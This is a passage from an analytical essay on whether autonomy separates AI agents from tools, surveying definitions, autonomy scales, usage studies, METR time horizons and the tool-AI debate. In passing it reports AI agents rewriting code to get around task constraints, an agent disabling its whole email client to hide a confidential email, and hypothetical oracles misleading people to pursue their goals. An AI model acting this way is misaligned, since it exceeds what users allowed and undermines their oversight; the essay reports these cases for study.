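George's follower also causes trouble for the stronger idea that autonomous agents generate their own goals. Luck and d'Inverno's later note, *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, cites Franklin and Graesser's "own agenda" in support of this idea, but the follower suggests that having one's own agenda and generating one's own goals differ more than the note implies. If a drive to obey counts as a motivation, the follower generates a new goal each time George speaks, and he is autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's definition. The coding agent is then autonomous as well, and the fourth premise is false.

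If a drive to obey does not count, the obvious reason is that somebody else supplies its content. But Luck and d'Inverno illustrate autonomy with a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation, and they define achievement as fixing tyres onto cars. When the robot's power runs low, hunger leads it to drop the tyres and recharge, and when it is close to overheating it pauses. They call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them, yet somebody evidently decided that it should be motivated to fix tyres. They also define hunger as maintaining power levels, which sounds like a goal under their own definition, a state of affairs to bring about.

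If built-in motivations are enough for autonomy, fairly simple devices have it. Suppose a heating controller has one setting for comfort and another for economy, and picks a target of 20 °C when it detects someone at home and 15 °C when the house is empty. It generates its own targets from two standing preferences, much as the robot does, so goal generation becomes another weak meaning of autonomy. If built-in motivations are not enough, the robot fails along with the coding agent, and it is hard to think of any machine that would pass. Even a coding agent that chose its own projects could be doing so because a user ordered it to. The fourth premise therefore holds only on a strict reading of "own goals", but the looser reading does not preserve the distinction between agents and tools, because it counts the heating controller as autonomous.

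### Choosing the means but not the end

The fifth premise is false if some meaning of autonomy lies between the weak and the strong. The best candidate is the ability to choose the means to an end that someone else has set. According to Rehak, this is roughly what engineers originally meant by the word. On a conveyor belt or a robot assembly line, people specify both the goal and each step. An "autonomous" machine only had more flexibility about the steps, so Rehak prefers the term "automated driving" to "autonomous driving". Singapore's framework for agentic AI, as Raji and Bashir quote it, similarly describes independent planning that serves "a user-defined goal".

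This meaning separates the test cases much better. The thermostat, the payroll program and the backup script follow rules that a designer fixed, and the model in the workflow decides only what to write at each step. The coding agent decides which files to open, which commands to run and when to stop. It sometimes has more latitude than anyone intended. Ranisch and Salloch mention reported cases in which AI agents rewrote code to get around the constraints of their task. The user still set the goal in those cases but had little say in how the agent pursued it.

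The route planner also chooses the means to a given end. Its user supplies the destination, and it selects from an enormous number of possible routes, none of which a programmer wrote down. Yet Karnofsky used this kind of program as his model of a tool. One can reply that the planner does not carry out its choice. That may be correct, but it separates agents from tools by whether they act on their own output, which is a different condition from autonomy.

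What counts as choosing is also unclear. The thermostat's designer fixed a rule but not the exact times the boiler would come on. The coding agent's behaviour also results from a fixed model, its input and perhaps some randomness. The difference seems to be that people wrote and understand the thermostat's rule, while nobody wrote the coding agent's rule or can work it out by inspecting the model. This difference is real, but it concerns what people know about the system as much as the system itself. If researchers learned to predict every edit from the model's internal workings, it would be odd to conclude that the coding agent had stopped choosing.

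Finally, whether something is an end or a means depends on how the task is described. Passing the test is the end if that is what the user asked for, but one of the means if the user typed "get this ready for the customer". The same edits therefore involve more choice of means under the second request. Most people would accept this, since a vaguer request leaves more to the agent, but it makes autonomy a matter of degree that depends on the request as well as the program. The intermediate meaning therefore weakens the fifth premise without quite refuting it. It sensibly separates thermostats from coding agents, but it puts the route planner on the wrong side and has no obvious cut-off.

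### How people judge an AI that chooses the means

Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary people care about the choice of means. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants in Britain and the United States a story in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after a conversation with a user, Henry Brown. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how much the AI and Brown each caused the losses, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without the AI's contribution and without Brown's.

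In the main comparison, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided. With low autonomy, Brown told it to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at that bank, so he set both the end and the means. With medium autonomy he asked only for money, and the AI settled on hacking. With high autonomy he merely mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided for itself to pursue money as a route to influence. Each participant read one version. The averages were:

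| Version | Who set the end | Who chose the means | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | user | user | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium autonomy | user | AI | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High autonomy | AI | AI | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When the AI chose the means (the medium version), participants saw it as the main cause. When it also chose the end (the high version), its causal rating barely changed, and the difference was not significant. If people's judgments depended on the AI generating its own goals, we would expect the rating to jump again. The pattern fits the intermediate meaning of autonomy better than the strong one.

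The experiment has some weaknesses. The low-autonomy story calls Brown "a malicious user" and has him order a crime, while in the medium-autonomy story he is an ordinary user with a harmless request. Participants may have shifted blame toward Brown because he behaved worse, not because the AI had less autonomy. Carro and Lagnado also recruited 159 people for this study but report groups of 54, 56 and 52, which add up to 162. More importantly, they asked about causes and blame, not whether the AI was an agent or a tool. People also say that a faulty brake caused a crash, so calling the AI a cause doesn't imply that it is an agent.

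In one of two follow-up studies, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to hack the bank and the person did it. The obedient person received a causal rating of about 83, against 62 for the obedient AI in the original story. People apparently think that following orders reduces a human's part in an outcome only slightly, but reduces a machine's more. Carro and Lagnado attribute the difference to a person's ability to refuse. If so, intuitions about George's follower, whom Franklin and Graesser call "he" throughout, may depend on whether one pictures a man or a program.

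In the other study, the AI consisted of a language model that interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78.4, the model 68.7 and Brown 25.0. This is weak evidence that people attribute agency more to the part that acts than to the part that plans. But the tool was also closer to the harm in the chain of events, and earlier research on chains of human actors found that the last one tends to get the highest rating.

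### Autonomy as one condition among several

A defender of the usual definitions can reply that nobody meant autonomy to separate agents from tools by itself. A definition can combine properties that other things have separately, as the definition of a square combines equal sides and right angles. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) take this position in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*. They define an agent as a computer system "situated" in an environment and capable of flexible autonomous action to meet its design objectives. They use "autonomous" in the weak sense, and accept that it applies to thermostats and software daemons. Daemons are programs that run in the background and react to changes, such as one that displays an icon when new email arrives. In their view, thermostats and daemons aren't agents because they aren't flexible. By flexibility they mean reactivity,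 pro-activeness and social ability, the other three properties on Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 list.

The combined definition classifies the test cases well. Like the thermostat, the backup script (a kind of daemon) and the payroll program fail because they aren't flexible. The route planner resembles MYCIN, a medical expert system that Jennings and colleagues exclude because it received its information through a user and gave its advice to a third party, without sensing or changing anything itself. The workflow fails because it takes no initiative about what to do next. The coding agent qualifies because it reacts to errors, tries another approach when one fails, and asks its user questions.

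The reply succeeds against the dilemma as stated, which concerned autonomy alone. To see what autonomy adds to the other conditions, we can remove it and check which classifications change. The first five systems still don't count as agents, because each fails one of the other conditions, and the unattended coding agent still does. The only change is for a coding agent whose user approves every action, which is the case people are least sure about. It counts as an agent only if autonomy is not required.

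Requiring autonomy is more useful outside the six cases. A drone flown by a pilot on the ground senses its surroundings and behaves very flexibly, but the flexibility comes from the pilot. Requiring autonomy makes clear that flexible behaviour must originate in the system being assessed. This clarification is useful but modest, and an assessor could achieve the same result by defining the system to exclude the pilot. The definition then relies on flexibility to separate agents from tools. Jennings and colleagues explain the most demanding part of flexibility as "opportunistic, goal-directed behaviour", but offer no way to measure it.

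The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the same structure, although it defines an AI system rather than an agent. The system must be machine-based and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and it must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It "may" adapt after deployment, so learning during use is optional. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, uses the weak meaning of autonomy: "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention.

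The European Commission's guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, confirm that the autonomy condition is weak. They interpret it as excluding systems that work only with full manual human involvement. A program still qualifies if a person enters its input, as long as it produces the output by itself. The payroll program therefore meets the condition easily, and the thermostat and the backup script meet it even more easily.

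The requirement of inference keeps such programs outside the Act. Recital 12 states that the definition should not cover systems that automatically execute operations under rules defined solely by people, which describes all three. The guidelines also exclude other categories, including basic data processing, simple prediction systems and programs based on classical heuristics (hand-made rules of thumb). One of their examples is a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with such rules, much like the machine that led Dennett to the intentional stance. The guidelines exclude these systems because they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. "Autonomously" must mean something stronger here than it does in the definition, since a chess program needs no help to pick its move. The guidelines give no figure for how much capacity is enough,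 and the Act's phrase "varying levels" sets no minimum level of autonomy.

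## What do scales and measurements of autonomy measure?

The AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" implies that autonomy comes in levels, and several groups of researchers have tried to define them. A good scale might avoid the dilemma about autonomy, because it would not need a single meaning of the word that fits every agent and no tool. If it ranked the payroll program and the backup script low and the coding agent high, people could debate the cut-off later.

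### From cars to software

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) explains that the levels differ in which driving tasks the car performs, who takes over when it cannot continue, and how restricted its surroundings must be. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends this system to artificial agents that work alongside people, grading how far an agent can make decisions independently of a human teammate.

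| Level | Cars | Agents, according to Mirsky | Example of such an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no automation | someone has hard-coded the task | a factory arm that repeats fixed motions even if the part is missing |
| 1 | help with steering | supports what a person does | a grammar checker whose corrections the user must accept |
| 2 | help with steering and acceleration | acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks | a robot vacuum cleaner that needs help with new obstacles |
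| 3 | drives itself, with a person as fallback | acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand over | a surgical robot that closes a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | provides its own fallback | acts alone continuously, but a person can override it | a warehouse robot on a fenced site |
| 5 | drives itself anywhere | acts alone in all conditions | a system that runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest |

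The driving levels cover only one job, driving, and one kind of machine, road vehicles. The standard therefore needs no rule to exclude lifts, although they carry passengers without an operator, as a level-5 car would. A scale for agents in general has no such ready-made boundary, because people disagree about which machines belong on it.

Shapira and colleagues, including Mirsky, applied this scale to the agents in their two-week experiment. They judged that the agents appeared to operate at level 2, because they handled sub-tasks alone but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. One agent had no means of deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. Level 3 would have required the agents to monitor their own limits and hand over in good time, and Shapira and colleagues did not count getting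 stuck and waiting as doing so. They made this judgment in the paper's introduction without a scoring procedure, but it shows that asking for help at the right moment can raise a system's level on this scale.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI system. Each level on the paper's scale corresponds to a role for the user, and asking for help generally lowers a system's level.

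Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles by imagining the same agent at every level. Each time, it has the same language model, can call the same functions and gets the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How they divide the work | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | The user plans and directs everything, and the agent helps on demand. | The user searches and reads. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code. |
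| 2 | collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. | The user edits the agent's plan, gives it the reading and keeps the data analysis. |
| 3 | consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. | The agent asks which literature to explore further. The user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over directly. |
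| 4 | approver | The agent involves the user only when it is blocked or needs a consequential action signed off. | The agent chooses the datasets itself, asks for a password, and has the user confirm the format of the final report. |
| 5 | observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch. | The agent turns the request into a finished report by itself. |

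The difference between a consultant and an approver is subtle, because in both roles the user answers questions. At level 3 the agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while at level 4 it has already chosen a format and asks only for a yes or no.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention to act and to carry it out. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, but regularly stops to ask for feedback, has more agency and less autonomy.

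Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and its environment. Claude Code's permission modes support this claim, because changing the mode leaves the language model the same but changes how often a person must step in. But developers have more freedom to lower autonomy than to raise it. They can make a highly capable agent ask before every step, but if they remove a weak agent's approval prompts, it may fail when left unattended. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, and note that a less capable agent can still work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

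Their proposed test, however, depends on capability. An "assisted evaluation" assigns a level according to how much help an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The assessor first runs the agent without any help. If it reaches the success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the assessor repeats the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent succeeds.

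Suppose the required success rate is 80%, and an agent designed for level 5, where it runs without its user, succeeds on 60% of the tasks alone and 85% with the user's approvals. The test places it at level 4. On easier tasks, the same agent with the same settings might reach level 5. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs with particular tasks, which differs from how much user involvement its developers intended.

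### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues tried to measure autonomy without running the agent at all. They studied ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting language models to one another and to functions they can call. Three researchers read each application's code and gave it a low, middle or high rating on five attributes. The ratings depended largely on particular settings:

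- Actions: an application that can only hold a conversation rates low, and one that can run arbitrary code rates high.
- Environment: the rating is high if the code runs directly on the host computer, and lower if it runs in a container, a sealed-off part of the machine.
- Orchestration: a fixed order of exchanges between the agents rates low, and exchanges with no set limit rate high.
- Human in the loop: AutoGen has a setting for human input, which rates low at "always" and high at "never".
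- Observability: a display that explains the system's activity to the user rates low, and the absence of any log rates high.

Eight of the ten applications received the high rating for actions, seven for environment, seven for human in the loop, three for orchestration and none for observability. Cihon and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.64 overall, which they describe as substantial, but ranged from 0.30 for actions to 0.67 for orchestration. Actions were hard to rate because developers can add custom functions that AutoGen's standard settings do not reveal.

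These attributes measure several different things. Running code outside a container increases the damage a program can do, but doesn't make it more independent of people. One of the ten applications, GPT-Academic, rated high on actions, environment and orchestration but low on human in the loop, because it always consults its user. Whether it is very autonomous or hardly autonomous depends on which attribute matters more. Agents with the same human-in-the-loop rating can also differ. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several ways to find information is more autonomous than one that seeks approval after every mouse click. They did not rate an agent's goals, because these depend partly on the language model and are not visible in the code around it.

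### Watching agents in use

Usage records show what people and programs do within the limits set by a program's code. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked on each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

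The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that greater capability was not the only cause, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. This supports Feng and colleagues' separation of autonomy from capability. But turn length is a poor measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous.

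Anthropic also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a function available to the model) from customers' own systems. It had Claude score each call for autonomy from 1 to 10. A low score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group. Automated checks that a computer system was still running scored 8.0, sending meeting reminders scored 7.6, and deploying bug fixes to live web applications scored 4.8.

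An ordinary script could do the first two jobs, so in real data, simple scheduled work ranks above software repair. The scores are rough, since Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgment rather than rigid criteria for each number, and could not see whether a person reviewed the work later. Still, the ordering makes sense if autonomy means working without a person's direction, because nobody needs to direct a meeting reminder when it goes out.

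The study calls autonomy a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Anthropic describes this as Claude limiting its own autonomy, but adds in a footnote that stopping to ask is in a sense a form of agency. An assessor who counts questions as dependence will therefore give a lower score to an agent that recognises unclear instructions than to one that guesses.

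### How long a task can it finish?

The best-known number in this area comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent six times on every task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

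P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, then one of the best models, at around 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added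 tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

According to METR, a model's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model can act autonomously. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work independently for 16 hours, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Researchers have sometimes treated task length as a level of autonomy, however. A comparison of scales by Cihon and colleagues, for example, lists METR's earlier task categories, from a few minutes to a month, alongside the driving levels.

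The test also holds independence constant. Every model works without a person to consult, so the differences in their results come from how well they perform. If a company then deploys one of these models but requires approval for every command, the model's time horizon stays the same although it can do nothing unattended. Anthropic found a similar gap in practice. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the time a person would need and the second is the time the program ran.

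The backup script, by contrast, may run unattended for ten years without having a ten-year horizon, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Copying the changed files every night is likewise one short task repeated about 3,650 times.

The time horizon is an imperfect measure even of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The figures depend on the kind of task, too. Newsroom America reports that, for the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the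 designs useful.

### The backup script outranks the coding agent

We can place three of the test cases on Feng and colleagues' scale if we consider only the user's role. Strictly, two of them do not belong there, because Feng and colleagues define an AI agent as software that includes at least one AI model.

The backup script starts at two in the morning without anyone taking part. Its owner can read the log the next day and can stop the script by deleting the timer. That makes the owner an observer and puts the script at level 5. The assisted evaluation gives the same result, since the script copies the changed files correctly without help.

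The coding agent that seeks approval for every command ranks below the script. It is at level 4 at most, and an assessor might well put it lower, because a level 4 agent involves its user only for blockers and consequential actions, while this one also asks before trivial steps.

A thermostat is harder to place because the scale combines how often a system requests input from its user with how far the user can intervene without being prompted. These usually go together in AI agents, but not in a thermostat. It never requests input, which suggests level 5, but the householder can turn the dial at any time, and level 5 allows the user no influence except the off-switch. If a landlord puts a locked cover over the dial, the tenant becomes an observer and the thermostat rises to level 5, although its mechanism has not changed.

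The script arguably does not meet Feng and colleagues' description of level 5. They write that level-5 agents plan over long periods and try new solutions when something blocks them, whereas the script does no planning and fails if the disk is full. This is a good reason to keep the script off the scale. But planning and recovering from failure are different properties from working without a user, so anyone who uses them to exclude the script is no longer relying on autonomy to do it.

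Mirsky's scale gives nearly the opposite result, because it builds such a property into its lowest level. The script, like the factory arm, follows a fixed procedure that a programmer wrote, so it belongs at level 0. The coding agent ranks higher, although someone has to approve its commands. Cihon and colleagues attribute another scale to LangChain. It runs from ordinary code at level 0, through programs that call a language model in a fixed sequence, to systems in which the model determines both the steps and an unlimited range of actions. This scale ranks the script, the workflow and the coding agent in the order most people would expect.

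These two scales succeed by grading how much the system decides. This is autonomy in the intermediate sense, the choice of means, and the scales share its difficulties. Mirsky does not explain exactly where hard-coding ends and deciding begins, and a robot vacuum cleaner at level 2 may also follow rules that programmers wrote. LangChain's scale avoids that question by counting only what a language model decides, so a chess program stays at level 0 however well it chooses its moves.

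The scale of user roles thus ranks oversight arrangements for systems that people have already accepted as agents. It cannot determine which systems belong on it, and the other measurements also require someone to choose first which systems to include. Cihon and colleagues examined only applications built with AutoGen, Anthropic sampled only systems that use its own models, and METR tests only AI models fitted with a scaffold. These criteria exclude a backup script regardless of how autonomous it is.

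### What the scales are good for

Feng and colleagues would probably reply that they intended this. They define an agent before they introduce the levels, and they offer the levels to developers who already have an agent and must decide how much it should involve its user. They could accept the ranking, because their calculator agent also combines high autonomy with little agency. The reply is fair, and the ranking is a problem only for people who use an autonomy level to show that something is an agent. But Feng and colleagues' notion of agency would not exclude the script either, since they stretch "intention" to cover any impetus for action, and a timer provides one.

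A user's role is more informative than the word "agent" for decisions about oversight. A company could require that any system with access to payroll records operate at level 4 or below, and everyone would know that a person must be available to approve consequential actions. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an independent body confirms the highest level at which an agent will operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's functions or environment. Feng and colleagues also warn against treating a lower level as proof of safety. If a level-4 agent can do something dangerous once its user clicks "approve", its risk is close to that of a level-5 agent that does the same thing alone.

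Inspecting the code is an easy way to check such arrangements before running the software. Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, which suggests that whoever chooses a framework's defaults has considerable influence over how people supervise the agents built with it. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container.

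Usage records can show supervision that isn't visible from permission settings. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often than new users did, but interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. Anthropic therefore advised policymakers not to require a person to approve every action, and to ask instead whether someone is in a position to intervene effectively.

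## Does a tool become an agent when it can act on its own outputs?

Scales of autonomy mostly measure how much a person takes part. In his 2012 proposal for "tool AI", Holden Karnofsky instead distinguished tools from agents by what a program does with its answer. In his instructions for each, both first calculate which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions would also score well. The agent executes A. For a route planner, P might be the speed of the journey, and executing A would mean driving the car.

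Because only the last step differs, Karnofsky thought programmers could turn an agent into a tool by replacing that step, as long as the software calculates before it acts. He believed nearly all modern software does. IBM's question-answering program Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have displayed its best candidates with their scores. Karnofsky also distinguished his tool, which has no goals of its own, from an "oracle", which in most discussions meant an AI that has goals but that people confine to answering questions. An oracle might mislead people to further its goals.

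Some people objected to Karnofsky's view that a program may need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is an action. He replied that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more. But he also allowed it a few safe, predetermined ways of fetching data, and thought programmers could gradually stop reviewing its data collection once they had seen it work. His tool may therefore take some limited actions, as long as it does not carry out its own recommendation.

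This test classifies the route planner as a tool and the unattended coding agent as an agent. If a user has to approve each command, the coding agent shows a proposed action and waits, so it is a tool or close to one. The thermostat is harder to classify because it acts without comparing possible actions. A heating controller that simulated ten schedules and ran the cheapest would count as an agent, though few people would call it one.

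### The pressure to let tools act

The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will not be content with tools. Part of the argument is economic. Suppose a person takes up a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, and a better program does the rest *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If the person initially takes half the time, speeding up the program can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. A trading firm that needs more speed has to remove the person. Human checking can also become a liability. In chess played by teams of people and programs, people at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

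Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a program learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. A program would learn little about gripping from a recording of random robot-arm movements, because hardly any of them would be successful grips. A program that controls the arm can try its best guess, learn from the result and try a better one. This is convincing for robot arms, but Gwern also counts it as an action when a neural network selects which parts of its input to process or how long to keep calculating. A program can do both and still only display its final answer, so these examples show that it helps a program to control its own calculation, but they don't show that it helps to act on the world.

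Gwern also questions the distinction itself, using Karnofsky's own model of a tool, Google Maps. Google presumably tests variations of the service on its users to increase usage. Drivers follow the directions, their driving changes the road traffic, and their phones report the new conditions back. Gwern suggests that the service may be a "secret agent" that pursues traffic and advertising revenue. Whether it is one depends on whether the drivers and the company count as part of the system. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend one that it carries out itself, since it is among its owner's most useful resources. The owner could still refuse to let it carry out the plan.

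Eric Drexler disputes the economic argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, outputs a translation and stops. It could know a great deal about the world without planning anything beyond the translation. Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people to hand over "tactical" decisions, such as steering a vehicle or launching a defensive missile. He thinks the pressure is much weaker for strategic decisions, because those take longer anyway and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, from which a person could quickly choose.

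Gwern and Drexler have both been partly right so far. As Gwern predicted, many people have wanted software that does the work and doesn't just give advice. *What is an AI agent?*, a LangChain post (Ou, 2026), cites a November 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents were experimenting with agents, though no more than 10% had scaled them up in any one business function. But people who use coding agents typically hand over small decisions, such as which file to open, and still choose the project themselves, which fits Drexler's division between tactics and strategy.

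Drexler counts agents as one class of product that provides services, so his services are not the same as Karnofsky's tools. A coding agent that fixes one fault and stops provides a bounded service, even though it acts on its own output at every step. Whether a task has an end is a separate question from whether a program carries out its own answers, and much of the argument about the safety of tools concerns the first question.

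### One task, three arrangements

Karnofsky assumed that a program first calculates an action and then either displays or executes it. A language model only produces text, so whether anything happens next depends on what surrounds the model. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 29 February as a date, so one of its tests fails. A developer could use the same language model to fix the bug in three ways.

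1. **A single prompt.** The developer pastes the date-checking function and the error message into a chat window. The model writes a corrected function. The developer copies it into the file, reruns the test and decides what to do if it still fails.
2. **A workflow.** The developer writes a script that runs the tests, puts the error message and the date-checking file into a prompt, saves the model's correction and runs the tests again. The steps always come in this order. If the real mistake is in a separate calendar file, the model never sees that file.
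3. **A model in a scaffold.** The model receives the request and a list of functions it can call. It writes a command to run the tests, and the scaffold runs the command and adds the error message to the model's input. The model asks for the date-checking file, notices that it relies on the calendar file, asks for that too, corrects the rule for leap years and reruns the tests. When they pass, it writes a closing message that contains no command, and the scaffold stops.

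*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes the third arrangement as the same text generation, run in a loop. The input to each round is the user's request, the latest result and a summary of earlier rounds.

The model's weights, the numbers set in training, can be identical in all three cases. If only the third is an agent, what makes it one must be the whole arrangement, not the weights alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, takes this view and defines an agent as a model together with surrounding software that lets it plan, act, observe the outcome and repeat. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that a system can have more agency than its parts, because agency can emerge from interactions among simple agents, people and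 the environment.

The weights still matter. Reid and colleagues add that the software alone is not enough for a competent agent, and that much of the recent progress came from training models specifically to plan and use tools. One could also deny that only the third case is an agent. A prisoner in a locked cell is still an agent, and perhaps the model in the chat window is one too, with fewer opportunities to act. Supporting that view requires evidence that the model itself has goals, which researchers have tried to get by measuring its behaviour. The engineering definitions avoid the issue because they are based only on how the parts fit together.

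### What the engineering definitions require

Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process, and LangChain's on whether a model decides the control flow. Ou divides control flow into three questions: who decides the output of each step, who decides which step comes next, and who decides which steps are available. In the date-checking workflow, the model decides only the output. In the scaffold, it also decides the next step. A system that writes new tools for itself and keeps them for later also partly decides which steps are available.

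A survey of systems that produce things such as documents, images and software uses a different condition. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artifact Creation*, require an AI system to construct or revise the product, keep track of its state from one decision to the next, and use at least one intermediate observation to redirect later work. The observation might change the next action, the part that needs revision, the branch that the system follows or the decision to stop. They write the choice of action as

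*aₜ* = π(*T*, *Rₜ*, *fₜ*),

where *T* is the task, *Rₜ* is the current state of the product, *fₜ* is the feedback so far and π is the policy. A process whose feedback never makes a difference to *aₜ* fails the condition. Wang and colleagues used this definition to screen the literature and kept 230 systems.

A thermostat fits the formula. The task is to hold 20 °C, the state is that of the room, the feedback is the latest reading, and a low reading changes the next action. The definition excludes the thermostat only because it is not an AI system that constructs something. Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition has the same problem, as does the loop that Reid and colleagues use to separate agents from workflows. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that chess engines and rule-based automation also have such loops, and they restrict their report to agents based on language models.

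The definitions based on control flow exclude the thermostat only because they specify a "language model". Without those words, they would cover almost any program, because ordinary code also chooses its next step according to its input. For example, a payroll program calculates overtime if a timesheet shows more than 40 hours. In the comments on Language Log's *What makes an AI system an agent?*, a programmer described an old stock-control system that ordered more goods whenever a shop's supply fell below a level its manager had set, and wondered whether it had been an AI agent. The linguist Mark Liberman replied that systems that are "agentic" in that sense are essentially as old as computing.

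Naming the component in the definition also produces odd results among newer systems. Anthropic notes that either a language model or a more traditional classifier can sort customers' questions and send each to the right department. Suppose a company has one of each and they sort every question identically. By LangChain's definition, only the system that uses the language model is an agent.

### Routers, loops and disagreements

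LangChain's earlier post *What is an agent?* acknowledges that a model that only picks between two paths meets the company's definition but is not what most people have in mind. The post therefore treats "agentic" as a matter of degree. Anthropic classifies the same design as a workflow. The two companies also differ over more elaborate designs, as the table shows. The table's last column covers only Wang and colleagues' condition on observations, not their other requirements.

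| Design | Anthropic | LangChain | Does an observation redirect later work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model sends each request down one of two fixed paths | workflow | agent, of a low grade | no, if it reads only the original request |
| One model drafts and another criticises, in a loop | workflow | agent, if a model decides when to stop | yes |
| A central model divides up a task and delegates the parts | workflow | agent | yes, if the results change what it does next |
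| A model picks each step until it has finished | agent | agent | yes |

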